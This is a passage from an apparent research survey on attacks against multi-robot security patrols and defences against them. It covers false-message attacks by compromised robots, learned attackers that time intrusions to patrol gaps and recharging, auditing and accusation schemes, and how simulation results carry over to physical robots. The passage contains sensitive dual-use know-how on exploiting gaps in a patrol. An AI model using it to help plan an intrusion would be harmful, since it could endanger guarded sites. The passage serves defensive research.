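In the navigation task, the lying robot took every job and completed none, so the team reached no destinations. Adding robots didn't help. Exploration continued because the station offered several jobs at once and each robot could hold only one, which left some for the others. When the robots instead bid for exploration jobs offered one at a time, a single lying robot stopped the work completely.

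The way a system assigns work therefore matters more to a designer here than the size of the team. A time limit, after which an unfinished job goes to another robot, seems an obvious precaution. In DTAP, which also uses bids, robots stop waiting for a bidder that stops responding, but the rules don't cover a robot that keeps winning bids for patrol points and never visits them. No one appears to have tested DTAP against such a robot.

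Deng and colleagues repeated some of the tests with three TurtleBot3 robots in a 2.5 by 5 metre maze. The navigation team again reached none of its destinations, and the team that bid for exploration jobs again failed to finish. Exploration under a central station took 27.7% longer, compared with 55.5% in the simulation with three robots. The maze was much smaller than the simulated building, which may explain the difference. The failures also occurred on the physical robots probably because they result from the rules for assigning work and have little to do with wheels or sensors.

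In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025) applied a similar search to collision avoidance, looking for false position reports that would push a robot off course, hold it in place or make it crash. They tested two leading collision-avoidance programs in two simulators and on small drones. Even one false report could cause a detour or a collision, and with five the attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time. The robots couldn't see each other and relied entirely on shared positions. A patrol robot with a laser scanner could check whether a teammate is really in front of it, so the same attacks would probably work less well.

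### Checking what robots say

The simplest defence is to reject messages that can't be true. Deng and colleagues suggest rules such as a speed limit. If a robot's reported positions are further apart than it could have driven in the time, at least one report is false. On a patrol, this rule would catch a robot that reports being at both ends of a building within a few seconds. Deng and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the rules can keep within them. The attacks that Yeke and colleagues found did this, as their false positions stayed within the sensors' normal error.

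A more thorough check requires other robots as witnesses. In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023) have a robot sign and broadcast an accusation when it sees something incompatible with a teammate's report, and the other robots pass the accusation on. The method assumes that honest robots never accuse each other by mistake, so every accusation proves that at least one of the two robots is compromised. It doesn't prove which one, because a compromised robot can make false accusations.

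Each robot matches accusers with the accused in as many separate pairs as possible, then ignores both members of each pair. In one example, robots 1 and 6 in a team of seven are compromised. Robot 3 accuses both of them, robot 0 accuses robot 1, and robot 5 accuses robot 6. The largest matching has two pairs, such as 3 with 6 and 0 with 1. The team then ignores these four robots and trusts the other three.

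In this example, the team ignores two honest robots because it can't tell who lied. Every pair contains at least one compromised robot, so the team never ignores more honest robots than there are compromised ones. It ignores all the compromised robots if accusations link every group of them to at least as many honest ones. The honest robots must also be able to pass accusations to one another without relying on the compromised ones, which may refuse to relay messages.

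Wardega and colleagues simulated this in tasks where robots tracked a moving target, synchronised their clocks or estimated positions. In the tracking test, 200 honest robots identified and ignored all 100 compromised ones within about 400 timesteps. An older method, which discards the most extreme reports, either failed to spread information about the target or never removed the false reports, depending on its settings.

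They didn't test the blocklist on patrol. If it blocked an honest robot there, that robot would still visit points, but its teammates wouldn't count those visits and would repeat some of them, much as if its messages had been lost. In a team of four with one compromised robot, blocking both that robot and an honest one would mean ignoring half the team. False reports of visits would also be hard to catch, because a good patrol spreads its robots out and there is rarely another one near enough to contradict the report. A robot that arrives later can't usually tell whether a teammate was there two minutes earlier.

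Wardega and colleagues describe earlier work by Ashkenazi and others (2019) in which patrolling robots surrounded a teammate they saw leave its proper route and blocked its way. This stops physical misbehaviour as well as false messages, but it takes several robots away from their own points, and they would have no reason to surround a compromised robot that keeps to its route while sending false reports.

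### Auditing every robot

*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 34 published methods for coordinating robots and found that a compromised robot could disrupt every one by sending its team false information. The survey included the perimeter patrols of Agmon and colleagues, which guarantee detection rates only if no robot is compromised in this way. Such a robot could open a gap in the perimeter by misreporting where intruders are.

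Their defence adds two small chips to each robot. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and the motors and radio. The attacker can reprogram the main computer but not the chips, whose own software is permanent. It works as follows:

1. The chips keep a tamper-proof summary of everything that goes in and out of the main computer, including sensor readings, messages and motor commands.
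2. Every few seconds, the robot sends some of its teammates the most recent part of its log, along with a saved copy of its state at the start of that part.
3. Each teammate checks this part against the summary and, starting from the saved state, runs the recorded inputs through its own copy of the program. If the outputs match, it sends back a token that is valid for a limited time.
4. If a robot doesn't have enough valid tokens, the chip that controls its motors switches it to a safe mode, for example by cutting the power to them.

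If the designer allows for up to *f* compromised robots, a robot needs tokens from *f* + 1 teammates, so at least one token comes from an honest teammate. A compromised robot can still do harm until its tokens run out. Gandhi and colleagues accept this because robots move slowly enough that brief misbehaviour is tolerable in many tasks.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the system on 25 simulated robots travelling as a flock. An attacker took over one robot after 15 seconds and had it broadcast false positions for the others. Without the defence, the other robots stayed away from their destination for the rest of the 150-second run because the false positions indicated that teammates were in the way. With the defence, the compromised robot soon shut down and the flock arrived almost as it would have without the attack. They also measured the chips' performance on a physical robot, but they didn't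 stage the attack on physical robots or test the system on patrol.

The chips cost about €3 each. In the worst case, the workload used 17% of one chip's capacity and 6% of the other's. The radio traffic is a bigger burden. A robot in the flock produced about 0.8 kilobytes of log per second, and sending that to four auditors takes roughly 26 kilobits per second, compared with about 0.15 for the flock's own messages. The chips are also much easier to build into a new design than to add to existing robots.

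The method is harder to apply to patrol robots because they often use laser scanners, which produce more data than such simple chips could easily handle. Auditors must also reproduce a robot's decisions exactly, which they can do for DTAP, CBLS, SEBS, ER and MNS but not for a patrol that makes random choices. A robot could generate its choices from a secret starting number and reveal that number in the log, but a compromised auditor could then predict the robot's next moves.

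The greatest risk is probably lost contact. Suppose a team of four allows for one compromised robot. Each robot needs two tokens, so if the compromised one refuses to cooperate, every honest robot has to stay in touch with both of the other honest robots. A robot that spends too long in a basement with no signal would shut down, and jamming could shut down the whole team. Longer-lasting tokens would prevent this, but they would also give a compromised robot more time to mislead the others. A designer would have to set the token lifetime by comparing the longest loss of contact the building is likely to cause with the attack duration τ.

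## Can a patrol learn to resist an attacker that adapts to it?

In most attack tests, only one side learns. Ward and colleagues trained the TCML attacker on recordings, so the robots couldn't react to anything it learned. Their result shows how vulnerable one fixed patrol is. A designer would probably respond to a bad result by changing the patrol, and a persistent attacker would then study the new one. Joint training simulates this exchange by having each side adjust to the other's latest behaviour.

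A simpler approach is to train the patrol against an attacker whose behaviour stays fixed. A patrol trained this way can do very well against that attacker but fail almost completely against others.

### Patrols trained against one attacker

Diaz Alvarenga trained one robot to guard ten points using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually makes the rewarded ones more likely. The program used the time, the idleness of every point and the robot's last ten moves to assign a probability to each possible next point. It received a reward of 5 for every attacker the robot caught. After each catch, a new attacker appeared, and the game ended when an attack succeeded.

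Each of the six attackers waited a random time and then chose its target by a fixed rule. One struck the point with the highest idleness, one always struck the most valuable point, and one multiplied idleness by value. The others used average idleness, idleness within half of the map, and a fixed set of preferences that put 86% of attacks on one point.

Diaz Alvarenga trained a separate patrol against each of the six attackers, then ran every patrol against all of them. The table gives each patrol's average score over 2,500 games against three of the attackers, and its lowest score against any of the six.

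| Patrol trained against | Score when attacker picks highest idleness | Score when attacker picks highest idleness × value | Score when attacker picks highest value | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest idleness | 118.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Highest idleness × value | 0.7 | 400.5 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| Highest value | 0.2 | 46.6 | 238.7 | 0.2 |
| A random one of the six each game | 37.4 | 207.7 | 77.6 | 3.6 |
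| None (always goes to the most idle point) | 24.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The patrol trained against the attacker that always strikes the most valuable point caught about 48 attackers per game. Against the attacker that picks the most idle point, it caught about one attacker every 25 games. It had presumably learned to stay close to the valuable point, since no attacker struck anywhere else during training and neglecting the other points had no downside.

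Training against a random mix of all six gave the best worst case, but 3.6 points is still less than one capture per game. Diaz Alvarenga, Basilico and Carpin first published this experiment in *Learning Generalizable Patrolling Strategies through Domain Randomization of Attacker Behaviors*. The figures used here come from the thesis, which corrects an error in one of the attackers.

A mix also prepares the patrol only for attackers like those in it, and all six have to attack when their time is up. When Diaz Alvarenga tried observers that attack only if they forecast a long enough gap, the patrol couldn't learn to beat them, even with a new reward for every turn it survived. The original reward came only from captures, so the program learned nothing from an attacker who kept waiting, and a patrol that deterred every attack would have scored zero. The TCML attacker also waits for a favourable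 forecast, so training a patrol against it would probably have the same problem.

Training also takes far more simulation than testing. Diaz Alvarenga's learning curves cover about 500,000 rounds of 30 games each, or 15 million games. Running that many is feasible on a simple graph, but it would be very slow in a simulator that models wheels and laser scans.

A patrol could try to work out which kind of attacker it is facing instead of preparing one compromise for all of them. Choi and Li (2025) apply this approach to a surveillance aircraft in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*. The aircraft starts with a list of possible threat types and plans for the worst of them. It then drops the types that don't fit its observations and becomes less cautious. In simulation, it gathered more information and was exposed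 to enemy sensors less often than aircraft whose plans didn't adapt in this way.

This works because each location's threat type is on the list and never changes. An attacker who makes decisions could imitate one type until the patrol had adjusted to it, then behave differently. A patrol guarding a building would also have little evidence to learn from, because it may never see an attack before the one it needs to stop.

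### Rewarding unpredictability directly

Guo, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Efficiency and Unpredictability in Multi-robot Patrolling*, trained a team of robots to balance short gaps between visits against visit times that are hard to predict, without guessing what rule the attacker follows. According to the survey in Palma-Borda, Guzmán and Belmonte (2025), *Cooperative Patrol Routing*, they used idleness and time entropy as measures and trained the robots with heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO).

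When several robots learn at once, each has to cope with teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. HAPPO deals with this by updating the robots one after another, so each robot's update accounts for the changes its teammates have just made. It also limits how much a single update can change a robot's behaviour.

Ward and colleagues say the drawback of learned controllers of this kind is that they are highly specific to one environment and one team size. HAPPO normally gives each robot its own policy, which would explain why the controllers are tied to one team size. A team of six has no policy for a seventh robot, and if one breaks down, the other five have never trained without it. A designer would need to retrain the team for each building and probably for each number of working robots, whereas DTAP and MNS don't need retraining in either case.

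Unpredictability is also only a proxy for resistance to attack, as John and colleagues' comparison of San Francisco patrols showed. A team trained to be unpredictable would still need testing against attackers.

Palma-Borda and colleagues show that learned routes can be useful on real street maps. They trained police patrols for three districts of Málaga, and the routes covered more than 90% of the 3% of locations with the most crime. They also wanted the routes to be unpredictable, but they measured success by coverage, so the result doesn't show how well criminals could anticipate the patrols.

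### Changing the patrol before an observer can learn it

An attacker who can watch only one point learns slowly, because each visit reveals just one more interval between visits. Diaz Alvarenga's thesis exploits this by modifying Delta, Basilico and Carpin's patrol, which moves with fixed probabilities and adds random delays. The modified patrol replaces the probabilities from time to time but keeps each point's share of visits the same.

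Suppose a patrol robot should make half of its visits to a server room and a quarter to each of two storerooms. Under one rule, it nearly always alternates between the server room and a random storeroom, so it usually returns to the server room after two moves. Under another, it picks the server room with probability 1/2 and each storeroom with probability 1/4, wherever it is. It then returns to the server room after one move half the time, but takes more than three moves one time in eight. The two rules produce the same shares of visits, but an observer who had learned the first would predict the robot's visits poorly under the second.

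A program can generate any number of such rules. It draws a random set of probabilities *q<sub>ij</sub>* for moving from point *i* to point *j*, then corrects them using the intended shares π<sub>*i*</sub>:

*p<sub>ij</sub>* = *q<sub>ij</sub>* × min(1, π<sub>*j*</sub>*q<sub>ji</sub>* / π<sub>*i*</sub>*q<sub>ij</sub>*)

With the leftover probability, the robot leaves point *i* and comes straight back. This correction makes the robot move from *i* to *j* exactly as often as from *j* to *i*, which keeps the shares at the values the designer set.

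Diaz Alvarenga tested the method against three observers, each watching a single point. One forecast the average gap between visits, one looked for the most similar run of ten past gaps, and one trained a neural network on 500 gaps. In the detailed results for 30 points, changing the rule protected most points better than keeping one rule. In the case comparing the three observers, the neural network had far more data but forecast visits worst at almost every point.

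In one version, the rule changed every 450 moves. With 30 points, that is about 15 visits per point, which gives a local observer very little to learn from. An attacker who can see the whole building would observe all 450 moves, so the method would probably be less effective against TCML. Changing the rule also can't hide how often the robot visits. In the server-room example, the robot returns every two moves on average under both rules, and a patient observer will eventually learn that average.

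Unexpectedly, observers who missed up to a fifth of the robot's visits did about as well as those who noticed them all. Missing a visit makes the gap between visits look longer, so these observers attacked more often. Some of the extra attacks succeeded when a better-informed observer would have held back, so the patrol had evidently been deterring attacks that would have worked.

Diaz Alvarenga also found a deterrent effect when comparing teams of five robots in which each robot patrolled its own region with teams whose robots all roamed the whole map. The robots caught a similar share of attempted attacks either way, but the observers attempted fewer attacks when each robot had its own region.

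These patrols make their changes whether or not anyone is watching, so none of them reacts to an attacker. For future work, Diaz Alvarenga suggests that the robot could model a simple observer and change the rule before the model's estimates become accurate. The robot would need only a record of its own visits.

### A drone that has to recharge

In the August 2026 study of a drone with a hidden battery level, both the drone and the attacker learn. The study models one drone that guards a cluster of valuable points on a 5 by 5 grid and regularly has to fly back to its base to recharge. The attacker chooses when and where to strike.

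An attacker can tell from the drone's movements when it will have to return to its base. If a full battery lasts 28 moves and the drone left 20 moves ago, an attacker who knows both numbers can work out that it must return within eight. The further the drone is from its base, the sooner it has to turn round. An attacker who waits until it is heading home can strike with little risk that it will turn back in time.

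Klaška, Kučera and Řehák had already analysed drones that must reach a refill station before their energy runs out, in *Adversarial Patrolling with Drones*, although the study presents the combination of recharging and a strategic attacker as new. They argue that models of such patrols shouldn't assume the attacker will wait forever for a good opportunity. Recharging leaves a patrol vulnerable even to an impatient attacker, because the opening recurs with every battery cycle.

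The study's clearest result came from a drone that followed a hand-written rule instead of learning. The drone stopped no attacks with an energy budget of 8 or 12 units, and about 70% of attacks with a budget of 28 or 36.

Travel to and from the base can explain a threshold like this. Suppose the valuable points are six moves from the base and each move uses one unit of energy. A budget of 12 gets the drone there and back with nothing left for patrolling. A budget of 28 leaves 16 moves on site, and 36 leaves 24. Raising the budget from 28 to 36 made little difference in the study, so something other than energy was probably limiting the drone by then, such as the number of points it had to cover alone. A second drone might then help more than a larger battery. The exact threshold applies only to this grid, and a different rule might do better at the same budgets.

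### Why two learners may never settle

The study first used deep Q-learning for joint training, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible action, and the player usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The drone and the attacker learned independently, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. The drone stopped about 25% of attacks in the first half of training and about 9% in the second.

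When a patrol and an attacker learn independently, each can keep adapting to behaviour that the other has already given up. Suppose a drone can guard either a north point or a south point, and an attack succeeds at the unguarded one. If the drone favours the north, the attacker learns to strike in the south. The drone then learns to guard the south, and the attacker returns to the north. The stable solution is for both to choose at random with equal probability, which stops half the attacks. Q-learning tends to miss this solution because it looks for a single best action.

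Cycling alone would give the drone good periods as well as bad ones. The drop from 25% to 9% suggests that the attacker gained more from learning than the drone did, although two averages can't rule out a long cycle.

The study also tested neural fictitious self-play, which is meant to dampen these cycles. In ordinary fictitious play, each side responds to the other's average behaviour so far. If the drone has guarded the north in 60 rounds out of 100, the attacker keeps striking in the south until the drone's record evens out. Each side still switches between north and south, but its long-run average approaches 50:50.

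The neural version gives each side two networks. One learns the best response to the opponent, and the other learns to imitate the mixture of its own side's past best responses. During training, each side acts mostly on the imitation network, so its opponent faces something close to an average of past behaviour. Exact fictitious play always approaches a stable solution in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Neural networks only approximate the averages and best responses, so the guarantee does not hold for them. In the drone study, this method also improved for a while and then collapsed.

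A lack of useful choices may be part of the reason. *A Minimal Decision Capacity Threshold Prevents Catastrophic Exploitation in Self-Play RL* tested Q-learning in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, after removing one player's ability to bet or raise. That player lost an average of 0.93 units per hand when learning continued and about 0.14 when learning was frozen. When the player could still bet or raise at one decision point, it lost 0.07, close to the result of perfect play.

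A drone with barely enough energy to reach its targets is in a similar position, because most of its moves are forced. The comparison is loose, since a low battery restricts the drone gradually, while the poker rule removes an option entirely. Repeating the joint training with 12 units and with 36 would show whether more freedom prevents the collapse.

### Measuring resistance after training

The share of attacks stopped during joint training is a poor measure of how secure the patrol has become. The 25% in the first half may have been high only because the attacker hadn't learned much yet. Exploitability avoids this problem by holding the patrol fixed and finding the attacker that does best against it:

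exploitability = best attacker's success rate − success rate if both sides play optimally

If the drone in the two-point example guards the north 70% of the time, the best attacker always strikes in the south and succeeds 70% of the time. With optimal play on both sides, the attacker would succeed 50% of the time, so this patrol's exploitability is 20 percentage points. A patrol that guards each point half the time has an exploitability of zero, but half of all attacks still succeed, so a designer needs to know the success rate as well.

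Finding the best attacker exactly is rarely possible on a realistic map. The practical substitute is to freeze the trained patrol and train several new attackers against it, preferably of different kinds. The strongest attacker's result is a lower bound on the patrol's vulnerability, because a better attacker may exist. The TCML trial tests DTAP, CBLS and ER this way, with an attacker limited to an hour. A patrol trained jointly with an attacker should face the same kind of test, since it may have learned to beat only that attacker.

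The drone study leaves its two most practical questions for later work: whether an attacker who can infer the battery level succeeds mostly while the drone is recharging, and whether the drone can learn to disguise when it will recharge.

### Schedules an attacker can learn

Designers can treat recharging as part of the patrol without waiting for those answers. Suppose four robots each patrol for four hours and charge for one. If they all start together, the building has no patrol for one hour in every five. If they take turns charging, only three robots are on patrol for four hours in every five. An attacker who has learned the schedule would strike during those hours, so the designer should judge security by how well three robots protect the building. With a fifth robot, one can always be charging while four patrol.

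Handovers need the same care. If a robot leaves its region before its replacement arrives, the region is unguarded until it does. The replacement should arrive first, even though this takes some patrol time away from other regions. Maintenance at a fixed hour every week is even easier to exploit, because an insider could learn the time from a calendar without watching the robots.

Varying when robots recharge makes the opening harder to predict. A robot that always returns with 20% of its charge left uses 80% on each run. If it returns at a random level between 20% and 60%, it uses 60% on average and makes a third more trips to the charger, but an observer who knows when it last charged can no longer tell exactly when it will leave. The robots would still need a rule to stop several from leaving at once. Placing the charger beside the server room would also help, because a charging robot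 could keep guarding the most important point.

Simulated attacks can show whether such measures work, provided the simulation includes charging. The TCML attacker would need the time since each robot last left the charger as an extra input. The designer could then compare the attacker's success rate while a robot is away charging with its success rate during the rest of the patrol.

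## Do the results hold for physical robots?

Nearly all the attack results come from simulated patrols. They hold at a physical site only if real robots move much as simulated ones do and a real attacker can see and do what the simulated one can. A designer choosing between strategies also needs the strategies to rank in the same order on real robots. So far, researchers have good evidence only about how the robots move.

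### The same patrol in a building and in a simulator

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys the causes of differences between simulation and reality and ways to measure them. For a patrol, the most direct way is to run the same program on physical robots and in a simulation of the same building.

Portugal and Rocha did this in 2013 with SEBS, on the 68-by-26-metre ground floor of their institute in Coimbra. They used up to three Pioneer 3-DX robots, each with a laser rangefinder and a laptop. The robots drove about 23 kilometres in all. For larger teams, they added simulated robots that exchanged messages with the three physical ones. A run ended when the team had visited every point at least four times. They then repeated the runs in Stage, the simulator underlying ROS Patrolling Sim, without changing the patrol software.

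The table gives averages over three runs, in seconds. The gaps are averages over visits.

| Team | Average gap, physical | Average gap, simulated | Gap at most neglected point, physical | Gap at most neglected point, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot | 334 | 330 | 409 | 406 |
| 2 robots | 173 | 166 | 311 | 310 |
| 3 robots | 119 | 116 | 230 | 202 |
| 6 robots (3 of them simulated) | 74 | 72 | 148 | 133 |
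| 9 robots (6 of them simulated) | 50 | 46 | 99 | 80 |

Portugal and Rocha report a difference of about 3.6% in average gaps between simulated and physical robots, and conclude that simulation is accurate but slightly optimistic. The difference was largest with nine robots, which they think is a sign that getting in each other's way affects simulated robots less.

The simulator was less accurate for the most neglected point, which matters more for security. Its figures were within 1% for one or two robots. The difference was 14% for three robots, mostly because of one bad run. The partly physical team of six went 11% longer between visits to that point than the simulated team, and the team of nine went 24% longer. For both of these larger teams, every physical run was worse than every simulated one. Six of the nine robots were simulated, so nine physical robots might have done worse still.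 A designer who relied on the simulation would probably underestimate how often a 90-second attack at that point succeeds.

The physical runs also varied more than the simulated ones. Portugal and Rocha link this to effects the simulator doesn't fully model, such as wheel slip and delays in processing sensor data. The variation could help the defence, because a less regular patrol is harder for an attacker to learn. Nobody seems to have measured whether this benefit makes up for the longer gaps.

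In three further runs, Portugal and Rocha shut down one of the three robots after 200, 400 or 600 seconds. The patrol continued each time, with average gaps between visits of 161, 140 and 135 seconds, which lie between the results for three robots and for two. The remaining robots treated a teammate as lost only after two minutes without a message. Until then, they may still avoid the last destination it announced, and an attacker who needs 90 seconds could finish in that time.

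The physical trials of DTAP are less useful to a designer. Farinelli and colleagues ran their software on three TurtleBots in a laboratory corridor with eight points to visit, varying the starting positions and the number of robots. They report that the trends matched their simulations, but the article gives no measurements. The trials therefore show that the software works on physical robots, but not how well it patrols.

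Their simulations suggest where a reality gap might come from. Localisation errors hardly affected the results, while robots avoiding each other caused the most variation, especially in narrow passages. Sometimes two robots got stuck permanently. Farinelli and colleagues left out every run in which a robot failed to reach its destination within five minutes, along with runs whose results differed too much from the others. That makes it easier to compare strategies under normal conditions, but it also removes the breakdowns that an attacker would most like to see, which a security test should count.

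### Lost contact and unequal speeds

Timing errors matter most when robots have to act together. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026) reports that some physical robots finish a commanded move while others are still moving. The same starting positions and commands can therefore lead to different situations. To check for this before using real robots, the researchers built a second simulator in which robots finish their moves at different times.

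The guarantees for perimeter patrols are particularly exposed to this problem, because they require robots to stay evenly spaced and turn at the same moment. Agmon, Fok and colleagues (2012), in *On Coordination in Practical Multi-Robot Patrol*, tested how well physical robots can keep their spacing. Two or three car-like robots drove ten laps of a 114-metre rectangle in a car park, navigating by GPS and compass and communicating by Wi-Fi. The robots always drove the same way round, so the tests didn't include random turns. They compared three arrangements:

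- With no coordination, each robot drove as if it were alone.
- With tight coordination, each robot waited at every waypoint until it knew that all its teammates had reached theirs.
- With loose coordination, each robot waited only for teammates in radio contact, and stopped waiting for any that had been silent for five seconds.

Tight coordination is the best arrangement in theory, but it failed in every run. The robots lost contact, and each waited for a message that never came. The other two arrangements always finished. Going by the published counts, loosely coordinated robots lost about 14% of their messages in teams of two and 32% in teams of three, even in an open car park. Random losses of that size did only modest harm in the MAGESim tests. The tightly coordinated robots failed because they waited without a time limit, which is easy to fix.

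Physical radios also tend to lose messages from distant teammates first. When Portugal and Rocha simulated SEBS robots that could receive messages only from teammates within two edges on the patrol graph, the team did about as badly as when it lost half its messages at random.

In the car park, three loosely coordinated robots took nearly five minutes longer to complete ten laps when they also passed on what they knew about each other, because they then waited for teammates outside direct radio range.

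The robots without coordination had the shortest average gap between visits. Agmon and colleagues attribute this to differences in speed. In the team of two, one robot took about 100 seconds per lap and the other about 80, although they were the same model. Coordinated robots must all drive at the pace of the slowest, so in 400 seconds a coordinated pair would pass each point eight times and an independent pair nine times.

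Agmon and colleagues extended the theory to teams whose robots move at different speeds. If one robot is at least twice as fast as the other, coordination doesn't shorten even the longest gap between visits, because the fast robot alone returns at least as often as a coordinated pair would. With smaller differences in speed, coordination can lengthen the average gap but still shorten the longest one. In the experiments, loose coordination did have the better worst case when each robot sent only its own status.

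The average gap is again a misleading measure of security. The figures below are calculated from the two lap times, assuming perfect coordination and no waiting.

| | Coordinated, both 100 s per lap | Independent, 80 s and 100 s per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between visits | 50 s | 44 s |
| Mean idleness over time | 25 s | about 29 s |
| Longest gap | 50 s | 80 s |
| 60-second attack, random start | 0% | 10% |

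An attacker who waits until the two robots pass close together would succeed every time against the independent pair. The coordinated pair would stop every 60-second attack if it could stay coordinated.

The earlier perimeter work suggests giving the robots the same random numbers in advance. This would let them turn together without messages, but it wouldn't keep them evenly spaced. At these speeds, two robots that start half a lap apart are side by side after 200 seconds. The faster robot would have to slow down to match the other, and the designer would have to calculate the guarantee for the slower speed.

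### Routes that change

Travel times in a building also change when people crowd a corridor or someone leaves a trolley in it. The attack tests used fixed maps, but Ward and colleagues simulated changing travel times in MAGESim in 2025. They tested the long blockages that cut speed to a tenth, fast and slow random changes, and a patrol of 16 university residences in Bristol using predicted traffic.

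They also designed a method that lets robots adapt without changing the patrol strategy. A robot records how long each route took and tells its teammates. Until some robot uses the route again, the estimate drifts back towards the average for all routes, losing about half its distance from that average in four and a half minutes. (The printed formula does this only if robots update their estimates at every time unit. Over longer intervals, it would pull them towards zero.)

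The table's second column compares the idleness of robots that don't adapt with idleness on unchanging routes. The other two columns show how much adapting changed idleness.

| Kind of change | Idleness without adapting | Effect of the method: SEBS, ER, MNS | Effect of perfect knowledge: SEBS, ER, MNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long blockages | 2.5–4.3 times | −23%, −21%, −4% | −32%, −29%, −7% |
| Fast random changes | 3.7–7.7 times | −1%, +2%, +1% | −18%, −14%, −5% |
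| Slow random changes | 1.1–1.5 times | −11%, −13%, −3% | −14%, −16%, −4% |
| Bristol traffic | 1.2–1.4 times | no overall change | −1.8% on average |

Adapting helps when a change lasts long enough for one robot's measurements to be useful to another. If conditions change fast, each measurement is out of date almost at once. In the traffic test, most roads became slow at the same times, so the best choice of road stayed much the same. Using just the last measured time made SEBS and ER up to 20% worse in that test.

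MNS gained little from any of this because it barely uses travel times. Ward and colleagues examined its network and found only very small weights on route information, so its low idleness must come mostly from how it responds to neglected points. MNS did just as well when they gave the robots badly wrong travel times on unchanging routes. SEBS and ER got worse only once the errors averaged about 32%. A designer moving a patrol from simulation to hardware therefore doesn't need to predict each robot's speed precisely.

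A blocked corridor is still a serious weakness. Even with perfect knowledge, idleness stayed at roughly twice its normal level or more, because no strategy can make a blocked route fast. An attacker could wait for a blockage or cause one. Ward and colleagues measured only idleness in these tests, so it is unknown how much a blockage would help the TCML attacker.

### Three robots in an office

The only physical test of the TCML attacker took place in an office, with three Leo Rovers running RAND. Ward and colleagues cut 25 recordings of 1,200 seconds each from longer runs, just over eight hours in total. Battery life prevented them from collecting enough long runs to test the one-hour horizon. They then fed the recordings to the same attackers as in the simulations, so only the source of the patrol data changed.

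The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 25.

| Time horizon | Attack duration | Random | Deterministic | Probabilistic | TCML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 30 s | 21 | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| 300 s | 90 s | 17 | 10 | 13 | 19 |
| 300 s | 180 s | 9 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,200 s | 30 s | 20 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| 1,200 s | 90 s | 18 | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 1,200 s | 180 s | 14 | 6 | 7 | 17 |

The full-knowledge attacker succeeded every time, so every scenario contained at least one opening, even for three-minute attacks. Such openings are typical of RAND. When Farinelli and colleagues simulated RAND with four robots on Cumberland, some point went unvisited for more than half an hour in each of three one-hour runs.

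With a 20-minute horizon and 90-second attacks, TCML succeeded 84% of the time and the random attacker 72%, a difference of only three recordings. The 95% intervals overlap for most of their length, running from about 65% to 94% for TCML and from 52% to 86% for the random attacker. Both attackers faced the same recordings, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But even if TCML succeeded on every recording where the random attacker did, plus three more, two equally good attackers would differ that way by chance one time in eight.

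The consistency across settings is better evidence. TCML beat the random attacker in five of the six settings and tied in the other. Its average lead was 5 percentage points at five minutes and 12 at twenty, compared with 7 and 18 in simulation. But all six settings draw on the same few hours of patrol, so their results are far from independent.

The tie came with the shorter horizon and 180-second attacks, where both succeeded 36% of the time. Under the published arming rule, TCML couldn't have attacked in time in that setting, so its nine successes confirm that the program differs from the description.

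The deterministic attacker beat TCML in one setting, succeeding in 100% of 30-second attacks at the longer horizon, compared with 92% for TCML. In simulation, it had done badly against RAND because robots often turn straight back, but in the office it succeeded in 48 of 50 scenarios with 30-second attacks. The points may have been too far apart for a robot to reach the next one and return within 30 seconds, so turning back wouldn't have helped. The simulated average also includes teams of up to twelve, so the difference isn't necessarily due to a fault in the simulator. Simulating the same three robots in the same office would have shown whether it was, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

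Ward and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few recordings, but say that the same general trends appear, with TCML ahead and performance improving with time. The evidence for improvement with time is weak. TCML's average success rate rose by 13 percentage points between the two horizons, but the random attacker's rose by 7 and the deterministic attacker's by 9. Neither of those attackers learns from extra time, so much of TCML's gain could be chance.

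### What a recording leaves out

The robots in a replay can't react to an intruder because their movements were recorded with no intruder present. With a real intruder in the office, a robot might notice someone from the far end of a corridor and raise the alarm before reaching the point under attack. Or its obstacle avoidance might make it stop for a person in its way, giving an accomplice more time. The recordings can't show which of these effects would matter more.

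The replayed attackers also received every robot's position and every point's idleness, which a person at a desk couldn't see through walls. In the earlier example with robots 10 and 40 metres from a door, a wall that hid the nearer robot would cut TCML's distance metric from 0.125 to 0.025, making the door look much safer to attack than it is.

Hidden visits would also spoil the training, because an observer who can't see the door would miss some of them and label some bad moments to attack as good ones. The network would then learn to be overconfident. Researchers could roughly estimate the effect by deleting from the existing recordings everything that someone at a chosen desk couldn't have seen, and then replaying them.

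A defender might exploit an attacker's blocked view. *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* analyses ways to make an attacker overestimate a team of robots. One applies when the attacker can see only part of the perimeter. Another adds dummies that look like patrol robots but can't detect anyone.

The simulation also leaves out the physical act of attacking. The simulated attacker appears at the point and succeeds after staying there for exactly τ seconds. A real person has to get there with any tools and may work faster or slower than planned. If robots visit a door every 100 seconds, a 90-second attack that starts just after a visit always works. If the same attack takes 70 seconds half the time and 110 seconds otherwise, it works only half the time, although the average is still 90 seconds. Ward and colleagues left out both covert observation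 and the attack itself because they depend so much on the site. They say the method does not replace a full red-team exercise, which would also cover people and cybersecurity.

Research on the people who watch the robots' video has a similar limitation. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026) used remote-controlled robots, recorded footage and actors. Its authors acknowledge that this setup may under-represent hostile behaviour and the ways people adapt to robots over time. For example, an employee who has worked beside patrol robots for months may know how to delay one, and these recordings would not show that.

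### Would the same strategies come out ahead?

Ward and colleagues expect real-world data to show the same trends, because ROS Patrolling Sim is so complete. The office test included only one strategy, RAND, so it can't confirm that the strategies would rank the same way on physical robots. RAND was also an undemanding choice for a hardware test. It relies on messages much less than DTAP does, so lost or late messages would probably harm DTAP more.

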